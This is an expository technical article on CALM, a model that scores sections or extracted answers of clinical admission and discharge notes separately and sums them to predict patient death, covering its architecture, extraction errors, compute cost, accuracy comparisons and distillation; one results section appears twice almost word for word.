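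The answers may also be wrong. When three doctors checked Schwethelm and colleagues' extractions, accuracy ranged from 92.2% for test results to 99.8% for allergies. *Dementia-R1* (2026) reports that a language model extracted 589 of 600 cognitive test scores correctly. The 11 errors included scores assigned to the wrong visit and three scores the model made up. At that rate, a set of 50 answers about one patient would contain about one error. Karthikeyan K and colleagues list invented answers as a limitation but do not measure how common they are. If the model wrongly recorded the example patient's oxygen saturation as 96%, the explanation would still show exactly how much this reassuring value lowered the estimated risk.

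Other answers depend on the choice of prompt or model. *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction to prompt, model, and schema* (Murin, 2026) used three differently worded prompts to extract the same 17 items from discharge summaries. Of the disagreements between prompts, 68.6% were between "no" and "not documented", a distinction that ClinStructor's "N/A" rule also requires. Switching between a small and a large version of the same model changed the extracted main reason for admission on nearly half of the notes. This is a concern for CALM because the reason for admission is among its most influential answers. However, Murin's models had to choose from 47 categories, and free-text answers may differ less in substance.

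One safeguard is to keep a link to the source. *VERGE* (2026), a system that extracts cancer symptoms from notes, gives a quotation and its section with each answer, and checks that the quotation occurs in the note. A genuine quotation can still support a wrong answer, for instance if the symptom belonged to a relative, so a language model checks the meaning separately.

Another option is to extract answers from one section at a time, as Schwethelm and colleagues do. Each answer then depends on a single section, so the contributions of a section's answers add up to its exact share of the score. The score is again a sum over the original text. But no answer could combine the old lung cancer described in one section with the new liver deposits described in another.

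### Inspecting and removing fields

Extraction also gives developers control over what the classifier receives. They can read the 50 questions and delete any about information the classifier should not use, whereas in a free-text note that information could be anywhere. Developers have to do this deliberately, since K and colleagues' list includes gender, employment status and living situation.

Developers can look for answers that reveal the outcome in the same way. Van Aken and colleagues' notes come from summaries that doctors finished at the end of the stay, and some of the admission sections contained phrases such as "patient deceased". A filter removed these, but it could catch only wording its designers anticipated. With extracted answers, such a phrase reaches the classifier only if an answer repeats it. Some questions are also easy to recognize as risky, such as the one in Qwen's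 list about the "current treatment plan", whose answer could reveal a decision to stop treatment.

Deleting a question can leave related information in the answers to other questions. In the invented example, removing the question about age would leave "81-year-old woman" in the reason for admission. Less obvious clues can also remain. In *Write It Like You See It*, Adam, Yang and colleagues (2022) removed explicit mentions of race from nurses' notes at two hospitals. Their best models could still distinguish Black from White patients, with AUC-ROC scores of 0.83 and 0.78, while 42 physicians could not do so accurately. Some clues were in the wording, such as describing a patient's family as "loving and caring", and short answers to fixed questions would probably lose many of these. Others were illnesses such as sickle cell anaemia and diabetes, which the questions about medical history are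 designed to capture.

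## Encoding each component separately and summing the logits

CALM starts from a document that already has components $x_1, \dots, x_M$, such as the eight sections of an admission note or 50 questions with their answers. K and colleagues define its calculation as

$$h_i = f(x_i), \qquad \ell_i = g_i(h_i), \qquad z = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \ell_i + b$$

The backbone $f$ turns the text of component $i$ into a vector $h_i$. The head $g_i$ turns that vector into logits $\ell_i$, one per class. CALM averages these logits over the components, adds a bias $b$, and applies softmax to get probabilities.

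All components share the backbone, but each has its own head, such as one for allergies and another for the physical exam. The backbones in K and colleagues' tests have between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters, so 50 separate copies of the largest would need 400 billion. If the vectors have 4,096 coordinates and there are two classes, a linear head has 8,192 weights, and 50 heads have only about 410,000.

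Separate heads are useful because the same words can have different implications in different components. If a component contains only the text below its heading, the word "None" gets the same vector under medications as under allergies, and only the heads can score it differently. When the component includes a question, the vectors already differ. Aug-GAM, by contrast, applies a single weight vector to every phrase.

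After training, $\ell_i$ depends only on the text $x_i$, so changing another section of a patient's document can't alter the allergies score. The model combines the components only by averaging their logits. However, the weights were trained on complete documents, so what the model learned about allergies may reflect the other sections that accompanied them.

### Why the separation comes before the backbone

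A seemingly simpler alternative is to run the backbone once on the whole document and add up a score for each token. In *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, Brom and Weigang (2026) tested this by replacing the usual head of Laya, an open model that chooses among options described in text, with one that sums a term for every token. On short requests with five options each, accuracy fell by 28.7 percentage points in Portuguese and 31.8 in English.

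The scores were also poor explanations of the model that produced them. Brom and Weigang calculated the exact Shapley value of each word in the Portuguese requests and compared it with the word's score. The average rank correlation was 0.024, no better than expected from shuffled scores. In the median request, 69% of the summed evidence lay outside the words, on special tokens such as the final separator. Attention had already mixed information across the request, so the sum was additive in positions but not in words. Letting the usual head add a small, penalized correction reduced the accuracy loss to about 4 points, but 58% of the evidence still lay outside the words.

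CALM avoids this mixing because it passes each component through the backbone separately. Brom and Weigang summed over single tokens, and their model fitted even its training data poorly, so the 30-point loss does not indicate how accurate CALM is.

Ordinary training does not produce an additive model either. *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models* (2024) fitted two simple descriptions to the outputs of language models. One was a generalized additive model, and the other gave each token a value and an importance. The additive model was less accurate, although the other had only one-fifteenth as many parameters. A developer who wants an additive model therefore has to build the sum into the architecture.

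### A worked forward pass

Take three sections of the invented admission note, with invented logits for the classes "survives" and "dies":

| Section | Survives | Dies | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present illness | −0.5 | +0.7 | +1.2 |
| Allergies | +0.2 | −0.4 | −0.6 |
| Physical exam | −0.4 | +0.5 | +0.9 |
| Average | −0.23 | +0.27 | +0.5 |
| Bias | +0.5 | −0.3 | −0.8 |
| Final logits | +0.27 | −0.03 | −0.3 |

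A difference of −0.3 gives a 43% probability of death. K and colleagues report the difference for each component, before dividing by $M$, as its contribution. The sections add +0.4, −0.2 and +0.3 to the final difference, each a third of the figure in the table.

Now suppose the patient is alert, with an oxygen saturation of 97%, and the physical exam's contribution drops from +0.9 to −0.9. The present illness stays at +1.2 and the allergies at −0.6. The average becomes −0.1, the final difference −0.9, and the probability of death 29%. This change in the exam would lower the final difference by 0.6 for any patient, whatever the other sections contained.

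### When a component is missing

If every document has the same number of components, dividing by $M$ doesn't change what the model can represent, because a plain sum gives the same logits if each head's output is $M$ times smaller. The division probably helps at the start of training, when the outputs of 50 untrained heads could otherwise add up to a very large logit.

With a missing component, the result depends on the rule for replacing it. Here are three options for the original patient if the note has no allergies section:

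| Rule | Final difference | Probability of death |
|---|---|---|
| Average the two remaining sections | +0.25 | 56% |
| Count the missing section as 0 and divide by 3 | −0.10 | 48% |
| Score the text "N/A" (here −0.3) and divide by 3 | −0.20 | 45% |

Under the first rule, the present illness section adds 0.6 to the final difference instead of 0.4, although its text and logits are the same. How much a section adds now depends on how many other sections the doctor filled in, so the model is no longer strictly additive.

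The second rule keeps the weights fixed, but zero is neutral only if the section's scores average zero. Additive models usually ensure this by centering each term's scores at zero, and Agarwal and colleagues point out that a developer can then remove a term without biasing the predictions. K and colleagues' equations for CALM don't include this centering, but a user can add it after training. If the allergies section averaged −1.0 over the training patients, centering would change this patient's score from −0.6 to +0.4, which indicates a higher risk than usual for that section.

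Karthikeyan K and colleagues' ClinStructor follows the third rule. Unanswered questions stay in the list as "N/A", so $M$ never changes and each head can learn a score for missing information. That score may be useful. For example, doctors tend to order a lactate test when they suspect serious illness, so a missing result could point to lower risk. K and colleagues do not specify how CALM handles a missing section when notes are divided into sections.

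### Training without labels for components

Nobody tells CALM which section of a note indicates danger. The only label is the outcome for the patient, and training minimizes the ordinary cross-entropy $\mathcal{L}$ of the final probabilities. The derivative with respect to one component's logit for class $c$ is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \ell_{i,c}} = \frac{p_c - y_c}{M}$$

where $y_c$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The right-hand side is the same for every component. If the patient in the worked example died, it is (0.43 − 1)/3 = −0.19 for the "dies" logit of all three sections. Training therefore pushes all three upward equally, including the one for a penicillin allergy.

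Each score comes to reflect its own text only after training on many patients. Penicillin allergies occur both among patients who live and among those who die, so the training updates to that score largely cancel. Drowsiness occurs more often among patients who die, so its score rises. The model thus works out for itself how to divide the outcome among the components, and that division is never checked directly against the labels.

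K and colleagues trained on all the deaths and an equal number of randomly sampled survivors, which left 7,027 training patients for the admission notes. The test data kept the original proportion of about one death in ten patients. A model trained on the balanced data therefore overstates the risk for ordinary patients. Subtracting about 2.1 from the final difference corrects this, and would lower the 43% in the worked example to about 8%. An additive model can include the whole correction in its bias, so the contributions don't change. The correction also preserves the ranking of patients, so AUC-PR and AUC-ROC stay the same.

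Training updates the backbone as well as the heads, using low-rank adaptation (LoRA). This technique freezes each of the selected weight matrices $W$ and learns a correction to it:

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r} BA$$

$B$ has $r$ columns and $A$ has $r$ rows. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank $r$ of 8, the correction has 65,536 trainable numbers, compared with 16.8 million numbers in the original matrix. All components share the corrections and the rest of the backbone.

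K and colleagues tried the same eight combinations of learning rate, rank (8 or 16) and scaling factor $\alpha$ (16 or 32) for both CALM and the black-box baseline. They trained each model for five passes through the training data, updating the weights after every 16 patients, and chose the best model by its AUC-PR on separate validation patients. The shared search makes it less likely that either method benefited from more careful tuning.

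K and colleagues found that CALM did worse when its backbone had already been fine-tuned for the task on whole notes. With the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, AUC-PR was 0.41 when CALM started from the fine-tuned backbone and 0.37 when it also started from the fine-tuned head, compared with at least 0.45 on both sets of admission data when it started from the original pretrained model. This may be because the fine-tuned backbone had come to rely on context from other sections, which CALM removes.

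### Packing the components into one sequence

Running the backbone separately on each component is simple but can waste computation. Graphics processors work most efficiently on batches of equal-length sequences, so software usually fills the shorter ones with padding, tokens that the model ignores. Krell, Perez and colleagues found in *Efficient Sequence Packing without Cross-contamination* (2021) that half the tokens in a standard version of BERT's Wikipedia training data were padding.

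The alternative is to place the components one after another in a single sequence and stop information from passing between them. Suppose that one component has two tokens and the next has three. The packed sequence uses the position numbers $[0, 1, 0, 1, 2]$ and this attention mask:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1&1&0&0&0\\ 1&1&0&0&0\\ 0&0&1&1&1\\ 0&0&1&1&1\\ 0&0&1&1&1 \end{pmatrix}$$

A 1 in row $u$ and column $v$ of the attention mask lets token $u$ take information from token $v$. The 1s form square blocks along the diagonal, with one block per component. Position numbers restart at each component, so every token has the position it would have if its component stood alone.

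This produces the same $h_i$ as separate runs, which one can show layer by layer. Before the first layer, each token has the same vector as in a separate run, because its identity and position number are the same. In each layer, the attention weight between tokens $u$ and $v$ is

$$a_{uv} = \frac{e^{s_{uv}}}{\sum_{v'} e^{s_{uv'}}}$$

where $s_{uv}$ measures how well the two tokens match. The mask sets $s_{uv}$ to minus infinity for tokens in different components. Their exponentials are then zero, so they vanish from the numerator and the denominator, and the remaining weights equal those in a separate run. The other operations in a layer treat each token individually. If the vectors entering a layer match those in a separate run, the vectors leaving it do too, apart from tiny rounding differences.

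CALM takes $h_i$ from a marker at the end of each component. Many language models pass information only from earlier tokens to later ones, so only the last position can include information from the whole component. The heads and the average work as before.

Krell and colleagues developed the same mask and position numbering to pack unrelated training texts together. A separator token alone does not isolate the texts, because attention can still cross it. This leakage reduces accuracy in their application, and in CALM it would also invalidate the explanation, because the score for allergies could then depend on the medical history.

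Packing is now a standard option in training software. Kundu, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Training Efficiency Using Packing with Flash Attention*, fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Mistral on instructions of widely varying length. Packing each batch instead of padding it raised training speed from 742 to 1,408 tokens per second and cut peak memory use by a fifth. Validation error was almost identical. On mathematics problems, whose lengths varied less, speed rose by only 36%.

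### Computing cost

Attention compares pairs of tokens, so its cost grows with the square of a sequence's length. Let the eight sections of a note have 10, 240, 90, 60, 10, 100, 10 and 20 tokens, a total of 540. K and colleagues compare three ways of running CALM:

- Separate runs without padding need $\sum_i L_i^2$ = 80,000 comparisons, where $L_i$ is the length of component $i$.
- Separate runs padded to the longest section need $M L_{\max}^2$ = 8 × 240² = 460,800.
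- A packed sequence needs $(\sum_i L_i)^2$ = 540² = 291,600 if the software calculates every pair and then discards those that the mask forbids.

The baseline processes the whole note at once and needs 291,600 attention comparisons. With padding, CALM needs more than the baseline in this example. This happens whenever the longest component makes up more than $1/\sqrt{M}$ of the text, which is 35% for eight components, and the present illness makes up 44%. With eight equal sections, CALM would need no padding and only an eighth of the baseline's comparisons.

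Software that skips the forbidden pairs reduces the number of comparisons for the packed texts to 80,000. Kundu and colleagues describe an implementation that skips them by using the restarted position numbers to find where each text begins.

But comparing tokens is only a small part of the work at this length. A language model also multiplies every token's vector by large weight matrices, at a cost proportional to the number of tokens. How To Scale Your Model's *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know* estimates that, for a typical architecture, the ratio of attention comparisons to this other work is $T/8D$, where $T$ is the sequence length and $D$ is the number of coordinates in each token's vector. For 540 tokens and 4,096 coordinates, the ratio is 1.6%. Applying the same estimate to each method gives:

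| Method | Tokens processed | Comparisons | Total work relative to the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole note (baseline) | 540 | 291,600 | 1.00 |
| CALM, separate, no padding | 540 | 80,000 | 0.99 |
| CALM, separate, padded | 1,920 | 460,800 | 3.52 |
| CALM, packed, all pairs calculated | 540 | 291,600 | 1.00 |

For a short note, CALM reduces the work by about 1% at best, while careless padding more than triples it. K and colleagues calculate an $M$-fold speedup for equal components, but that speedup applies only to the comparisons.

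The saving is larger for long documents and small models. With 4,000 tokens and 1,024 coordinates, comparing tokens with each other adds 49% to the rest of the computation. Dividing the document into 22 equal sections would reduce this to about 2%, cutting the total by almost a third. K and colleagues used the packed version for their discharge notes, whose length made the larger models difficult to fine-tune.

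A CALM user could also avoid some computation by storing scores, as Aug-GAM does for phrases. After training, the common answer "N/A" to a given question produces the same logits for every patient, so the backbone needs to process it only once per question. If a doctor corrects one section of a note, CALM needs to reprocess only that section, while the baseline has to reprocess the whole note.

### How CALM differs from a neural additive model

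K and colleagues present CALM as a neural additive model for text. (*Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) uses the same name for an unrelated model for tabular data, Conditionally Additive Local Models.) In an ordinary neural additive model, each input is a number with its own small network, which learns its whole function from the training data. CALM's input is free text, and its backbone has already learned a great deal about language before it is trained on patient data. CALM can therefore give a sensible score to an answer that never occurred in training, such as an unusual description of drowsiness.

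A closer numerical relative is the neural basis model, which Radenovic, Dubey and Mahajan (2022), in *Neural Basis Models for Interpretability*, designed for tables with many columns. A single network turns any feature's value into $B$ numbers, $h_1, \dots, h_B$, and each feature has its own weights for combining them:

$$f_i(x_i) = \sum_{k=1}^{B} a_{ik}\, h_k(x_i)$$

If CALM's heads are linear, its logits have exactly this form. The shared network corresponds to the backbone, and the weights $a_{ik}$ correspond to the head for component $i$.

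Sharing one network across features saves parameters even when the networks are small. In the configurations that Radenovic and colleagues compare, 50 features need about 320,000 parameters with separate networks and 68,000 with a shared one. Sharing also made the learned functions more stable. When the researchers retrained both models from different random starting points, the neural additive model's functions often diverged, especially where data were scarce, but the neural basis model's varied much less.

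A function of one number can be drawn as a curve that shows its behavior over the whole range. Free text has no axis to plot against, so although one can calculate CALM's score for any particular answer, no single plot covers all the ways a doctor might describe a patient's mental state.

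## Accuracy compared with fine-tuning on the whole text

CALM and its black-box baseline have the same backbones, training patients and hyperparameter search, so the difference between their scores estimates the cost of scoring components separately. K and colleagues compared the two on three sets of intensive care data:

- Admission notes divided into 8 sections. The task is to predict death in hospital.
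- Answers to 50 questions about the same admission notes, with the same outcome. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash extracted the answers.
- Discharge notes divided into 22 sections. These come from MIMIC-IV, a later database from the same Boston hospital, and the task is to predict death within 30 days of leaving hospital.

For the first two, they used seven open models as backbones: three sizes of Qwen3 (0.6, 1.7 and 8 billion parameters), Gemma 3, Phi-3.5-mini, and the medical versions of the last two, MedGemma and MediPhi. The discharge notes were often too long for the Phi models, and the largest Qwen3 was difficult to train on them, so the comparison on those notes has only four backbones. The training sets contain about as many deaths as survivors, while the test sets keep the natural proportions.

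These are the average scores over all backbones, with differences calculated before rounding:

| Data | Measure | Whole text | CALM | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admission notes | AUC-PR | 0.505 | 0.473 | −0.032 |
| | AUC-ROC | 0.865 | 0.854 | −0.011 |
| Questions and answers | AUC-PR | 0.456 | 0.437 | −0.019 |
| | AUC-ROC | 0.853 | 0.836 | −0.016 |
| Discharge notes | AUC-PR | 0.256 | 0.264 | +0.008 |
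| | AUC-ROC | 0.868 | 0.862 | −0.006 |

K and colleagues describe CALM's performance as comparable to the baseline's. On the admission notes, random guessing would score an AUC-PR (roughly, precision averaged over all levels of recall) of 0.104, and CALM keeps 92% of the baseline's improvement over that score. Suppose a hospital wants to identify half of the 1,020 test patients who died, and precision at that point equals the average. Along with those 510 patients, the baseline would flag 500 survivors and CALM would flag about 570. Whether 70 extra false alarms among almost 10,000 patients matter depends on what the hospital does when a patient is flagged.

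## Accuracy compared with fine-tuning on the whole text

CALM and its black-box baseline have the same backbones, training patients and hyperparameter search, so the difference between their scores estimates the cost of scoring components separately. K and colleagues compared the two on three sets of intensive care data:

- Admission notes divided into 8 sections. The task is to predict death in hospital.
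- Answers to 50 questions about the same admission notes, with the same outcome. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash extracted the answers.
- Discharge notes divided into 22 sections. These come from MIMIC-IV, a later database from the same Boston hospital, and the task is to predict death within 30 days of leaving hospital.

For the first two, they used seven open models as backbones: three sizes of Qwen3 (0.6, 1.7 and 8 billion parameters), Gemma 3, Phi-3.5-mini, and medical versions of the last two (MedGemma and MediPhi). The discharge notes were often too long for the Phi models, and the largest Qwen3 was difficult to train on them, so the comparison on discharge notes has only four backbones. The training sets contain about as many deaths as survivors, while the test sets keep the natural proportions.

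These are the average scores over all backbones, with differences calculated before rounding:

| Data | Measure | Whole text | CALM | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admission notes | AUC-PR | 0.505 | 0.473 | −0.032 |
| | AUC-ROC | 0.865 | 0.854 | −0.011 |
| Questions and answers | AUC-PR | 0.456 | 0.437 | −0.019 |
| | AUC-ROC | 0.853 | 0.836 | −0.016 |
| Discharge notes | AUC-PR | 0.256 | 0.264 | +0.008 |
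| | AUC-ROC | 0.868 | 0.862 | −0.006 |

K and colleagues describe CALM's performance as comparable to that of the whole-text baseline. On the admission notes, CALM keeps 92% of the baseline's improvement over random guessing, which would score 0.104 in AUC-PR (roughly, precision averaged over all levels of recall). If precision at 50% recall equals that average, a hospital using the baseline to identify 510 of the 1,020 test patients who died would also flag 500 survivors. With CALM, it would flag about 570. Whether 70 extra false alarms among almost 10,000 patients matter depends on what the hospital does with an alarm.

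On the discharge notes, CALM has a higher AUC-PR than fine-tuning on the whole text with all four backbones. However, its average AUC-ROC is lower, and its average F1 score is 0.312 compared with 0.322. K and colleagues describe the two as "on par", which fits these results better than saying that adding up scores improved accuracy.

A plausible reason CALM loses less here is that the discharge training set has only 2,534 patients, about a third as many as the admission notes, and much longer documents. With so few examples, a model that reads everything at once can learn accidental combinations of details, but CALM can't represent combinations across sections. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) similarly reports that generalized additive models remain competitive with neural networks on tabular data, particularly for small datasets. Training both models on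 2,500 of the admission notes would test this explanation, but K and colleagues did not do so.

### How much small differences mean

K and colleagues report one score for each combination of model and dataset, without error bars or repeated runs. Each score depends partly on chance, because testing on a different sample of patients or retraining the same model from a different random starting point would give a different score.

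A common approximation for the first source of error, given an AUC-PR of $A$ and $n$ positive cases, is a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{A(1-A)}{n}}$$

This is about 0.016 for the admission notes, which include 1,020 deaths, and 0.027 for the discharge notes, which include 261. Both models classify the same patients, so some of the error cancels in the comparison. Even so, the discharge result of +0.008 is too small to distinguish from zero. Four backbones agree on it, but this adds little evidence because all four scores depend on the same 261 deaths.

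The loss on the admission data is better established. Whole-text fine-tuning has the higher AUC-PR in all 14 comparisons, seven on notes and seven on answers, and the average loss on notes is twice its standard error. The gaps for individual backbones are less certain, because in a later experiment with Gemma 3, changing one training setting from 0.4 to 0.6 raised AUC-PR from 0.504 to 0.524. A difference of 0.01 or 0.02 between two single runs is therefore weak evidence that one method is more accurate.

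As of early December 2026, no other group appears to have published a replication of CALM or a test of it outside medicine, so its accuracy on insurance claims, legal forms or survey responses is unknown. The three datasets also overlap, since two describe the same patients and all three come from one hospital.

### Does the loss grow with model size?

The three sizes of Qwen3 share a design, so they offer the best available evidence on this question:

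| Backbone | Whole text, notes (AUC-PR) | CALM, notes (AUC-PR) | Loss, notes (AUC-PR) | Loss, notes (AUC-ROC) | Loss, answers (AUC-PR) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.457 | 0.448 | 0.009 | 0.009 | 0.012 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.494 | 0.470 | 0.024 | 0.010 | 0.031 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.532 | 0.496 | 0.036 | 0.012 | 0.016 |

On the admission notes, the AUC-PR loss quadruples from the smallest model to the largest. This may be because larger models are better at connecting facts in different sections, an ability that wouldn't help CALM. If so, additive models could lose even more accuracy with the strongest current language models, which are far larger than 8 billion parameters.

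But the trend is much weaker on AUC-ROC, and the middle-sized model has the largest loss on the answers. With one run per size, the data fit both a loss that grows steadily with model size and one that hardly changes.

CALM improves with a larger backbone. With 8 billion parameters, it scores about the same on admission notes as whole-text fine-tuning with 1.7 billion (0.496 and 0.494). On this evidence, a developer could make up for the accuracy lost to the additive design by using a backbone almost five times larger, if the application can run a model that large.

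Medical pretraining did not clearly help. On the admission notes, MedGemma scored about the same as Gemma 3 with both methods, and MediPhi scored below Phi-3.5-mini with both. MediPhi also had the largest drop of any backbone, from 0.508 to 0.455.

### Extracting answers and adding up their scores

The questions and answers come from the admission notes, so one can separate the cost of extracting them from the cost of adding up their scores. Each cell gives the average AUC-PR, followed by the average AUC-ROC:

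| Input | Whole text | CALM |
|---|---|---|
| Sections of the note | 0.505, 0.865 | 0.473, 0.854 |
| 50 questions and answers | 0.456, 0.853 | 0.437, 0.836 |

Replacing a black box that reads the note with a sum over 50 answers lowers AUC-PR by 0.069. Extracting the answers accounts for 72% of this drop, and summing them accounts for the rest. Comparing CALM only with a black box that reads the same answers therefore leaves out most of the drop. The sum over answers keeps 83% of the improvement over chance achieved by the black box that reads the note.

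The loss divides differently under AUC-ROC, where extraction lowers the score by 0.012 and summing lowers it by 0.016. AUC-PR depends heavily on the patients at the very top of the ranking, while AUC-ROC counts all pairs of patients equally. The division probably differs because extraction loses details that identify a few patients at extreme risk. For instance, none of the 50 questions covers whether the patient has declined resuscitation, which would be a strong signal in any note that mentions it.

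Some of the lost accuracy may also have come from leakage, because a black-box model given the full note can use any phrases revealing the outcome that van Aken and colleagues' filter missed. Without measuring this leakage, we can't tell how much of the drop in accuracy from extraction is a real loss.

A better extracting model might reduce that loss of accuracy. In earlier tests by Karthikeyan K and colleagues, extraction with Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5 lowered AUC-ROC by 0.029 on average, compared with 0.012 here. They had predicted that more powerful models would help, and had suggested Gemini. But the two experiments used different classifiers and test sets, so the extracting model may not be the only cause of the smaller drop.

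When notes have reliable headings, using the sections is more accurate than using the 50 answers. CALM applied to sections has a higher average AUC-PR than a black box applied to the answers (0.473 against 0.456), and scores higher with six of the seven backbones. The answers give a much more detailed explanation but lower the average AUC-PR by a further 0.036.

### Training CALM to imitate the black box

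Besides adding terms for pairs of sections, K and colleagues tried to recover the lost accuracy through distillation. Their method, CALM-Distill, first fine-tunes a black-box model, the teacher, on the whole text. It then trains an ordinary CALM model, the student, on the same patients with the same type of backbone, using both the teacher's probabilities and the true outcomes.

Its loss combines two terms:

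$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} + \lambda\,\tau^2 \sum_{c} q_c^{\text{teacher}} \log \frac{q_c^{\text{teacher}}}{q_c^{\text{student}}}$$

The first term is the usual cross-entropy with the true outcome. The sum in the second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when student and teacher give identical probabilities and grows as their probabilities differ more. The weight $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, balances the two terms. Each $q$ is a softmax of a model's logits, which are first divided by a temperature $\tau$. K and colleagues set $\tau$ to 2. A temperature above 1 makes the probabilities less extreme, and the factor $\tau^2$ compensates for the resulting weaker training signal.

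The derivative with respect to one component's logit shows what changes:

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \ell_{i,c}} = \frac{1}{M}\Bigl[(1-\lambda)(p_c - y_c) + \lambda\,\tau\,(q_c^{\text{student}} - q_c^{\text{teacher}})\Bigr]$$

CALM gave the earlier patient with three sections a 43% probability of death. If that patient died, the derivative for each section's "dies" logit is −0.19 with cross-entropy alone, however predictable the death was. With $\lambda = 0.6$, the derivative also depends on the teacher's prediction. If the teacher gave a 95% probability of death, it is −0.22, slightly stronger than with cross-entropy alone. If the teacher gave 55%, it is −0.10, and training raises the scores only about half as strongly as with cross-entropy alone.

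Training on the teacher's predictions probably helps because whether a patient died is a noisy label. Two patients with the same 55% risk may have opposite outcomes, and ordinary training pushes the scores up for one and down for the other. The teacher gives both patients a similar probability, which is a steadier target. Its estimate may also reflect interactions between sections. CALM can't reproduce those interactions, but it can learn a sum that comes close to the teacher's output.

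K and colleagues tested CALM-Distill on the admission notes, with five backbones and three values of $\lambda$:

| Model | Average AUC-PR | Average AUC-ROC |
|---|---|---|
| CALM | 0.475 | 0.854 |
| CALM-Distill, $\lambda = 0.2$ | 0.487 | 0.859 |
| CALM-Distill, $\lambda = 0.4$ | 0.489 | 0.863 |
| CALM-Distill, $\lambda = 0.6$ | 0.494 | 0.864 |
| Teacher | 0.503 | 0.864 |

CALM-Distill had a higher AUC-PR than plain CALM in 14 of the 15 settings. The exception was the smallest Qwen3 at $\lambda = 0.4$, where the difference was only 0.003. Depending on $\lambda$, distillation recovered between 43% and 68% of the average AUC-PR loss, and at $\lambda = 0.6$ it recovered nearly all of the loss in AUC-ROC. The best averages came at the highest weight tested, so a higher weight might do better.

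With Gemma 3 and $\lambda = 0.6$, the student had a higher AUC-PR than its teacher, 0.524 against 0.510. This can happen because the student also learns from the true outcomes, and its additive structure may prevent some overfitting. But the difference is smaller than the standard error, and the teacher had the higher AUC-PR in the other 14 settings.

The comparison also slightly favours CALM, because K and colleagues used distillation only to train the additive model. Distillation can improve a student even when it has the same architecture as its teacher, so a second whole-text model distilled from the teacher might also have gained some accuracy.

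CALM-Distill is still a sum of separate scores, so its contributions are as exact as those of plain CALM, but they describe the student model, not the teacher. The main practical drawback is the extra training, since the developer has to fine-tune the black-box teacher before training the student.

### Starting from the black box's weights

Copying the teacher's weights made CALM worse with the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 and with the two smaller versions, though it seems a more direct way to transfer what the teacher has learned. Starting from the fine-tuned backbone, the two smaller versions had AUC-PR scores of 0.299 and 0.390. Copying the fine-tuned head as well lowered them to 0.273 and 0.376. K and colleagues don't name the dataset, but these scores are below those of ordinary CALM on either set of admission data. The drop was largest for the smallest model, at least 0.119.

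Distillation trains the student to match the teacher's answers but lets it reach them in a different way. Copying the teacher's weights also copies its method, which depends on having the entire note. The copied head was trained on vectors that summarize a whole patient, but it must now score a single section. Further training could in principle correct both problems, but five passes with low-rank updates may not be enough.

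Alternatively, the fine-tuned backbone may have partly memorized the training patients, which would let CALM fit their outcomes quickly without learning much that applies to new patients. K and colleagues' results don't distinguish between these explanations.

Aug-GAM, which sums phrase scores, showed the opposite effect when BERT was fine-tuned first. Text length may explain the difference. BERT had trained on sentences and short documents, which are closer in length to the phrases it later scored, while CALM's backbone had trained only on complete notes. If text length is the reason, fine-tuning on a mixture of complete notes and single sections might give CALM a better starting point.

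### Is there a general trade-off?

K and colleagues call a small loss of accuracy "an expected trade-off for interpretability". This is the conventional view, and Mumuni and Mumuni, for example, write that more accurate families of models are generally less explainable. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin has disputed this view for years. In 2019, she argued that high-stakes decisions should use models that are interpretable from the start instead of explanations of black boxes.

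In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, Rudin (2025) bases the argument on noise. A problem is noisy if the same input can lead to different outcomes, as when two people have identical records but only one repays a loan. Noise makes models generalize worse, so developers restrict themselves to simpler ones. Many different models then perform about equally well, which the statistician Leo Breiman called the Rashomon effect. If simple functions can approximate complex ones closely, some of these good models will be simple.

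Rudin supports this with a project to predict manhole fires and explosions in New York, where complex methods gave no improvement over logistic regression. The simpler model also let engineers find problems in the data, so interpretability increased accuracy overall. Rudin also cites Bruce Hoadley of the credit-scoring company Fair Isaac, who reported that an interpretable scorecard slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 connection weights.

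The argument holds only if the outcome is noisy and the simple models can approximate the complex ones. Rudin accepts that very complex networks dominate computer vision and language, and attributes this to the lack of noise in those problems. For example, whether a given picture contains a chair does not vary by chance.

Predicting death from clinical notes falls on both sides of this division. Understanding the note is a language problem, but the outcome is noisy even for someone who understands the note perfectly. CALM uses a large network to process the note and simplifies only how it combines the results. Its modest losses in accuracy are consistent with Rudin's account but don't really test it, because Rudin's simple models fit on an index card or a sheet of paper, while a single CALM score can involve billions of parameters.

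Product reviews offer another case where the labels are noisy but the input is text. Atrey, Brundage and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Accuracy-Interpretability Trade-Off*, predicted star ratings for Amazon reviews in four product categories. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time, and the average accuracies were:

| Model | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression on TF-IDF weights | 50.5 |
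| Neural network on TF-IDF weights | 50.8 |
| BERT, already fine-tuned on product reviews | 54.6 |
| Logistic regression on TF-IDF weights and BERT's rating | 55.4 |

Replacing logistic regression with a neural network on the same word weights barely improved accuracy, as Rudin would expect, but using a language model to read the review raised it by four points. In this comparison, accuracy depended more on how the classifier read the text than on how it combined the evidence. This is encouraging for CALM, which reads the text with a language model and then simply adds up the evidence, although BERT also had the advantage of earlier training on reviews.

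In tests on tabular data, strictly additive models scored slightly lower than black boxes. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, Selbæk and Hammer (2026) compared models on 13 datasets. Four types of black box had an average AUC-ROC of 0.917, compared with 0.900 for an additive model and 0.883 for a linear model. They take this as evidence against Rudin, and suggest keeping the accurate black box and explaining it afterwards. A simple sum built from the black box's SHAP values scored 0.895, almost as high as the additive model.

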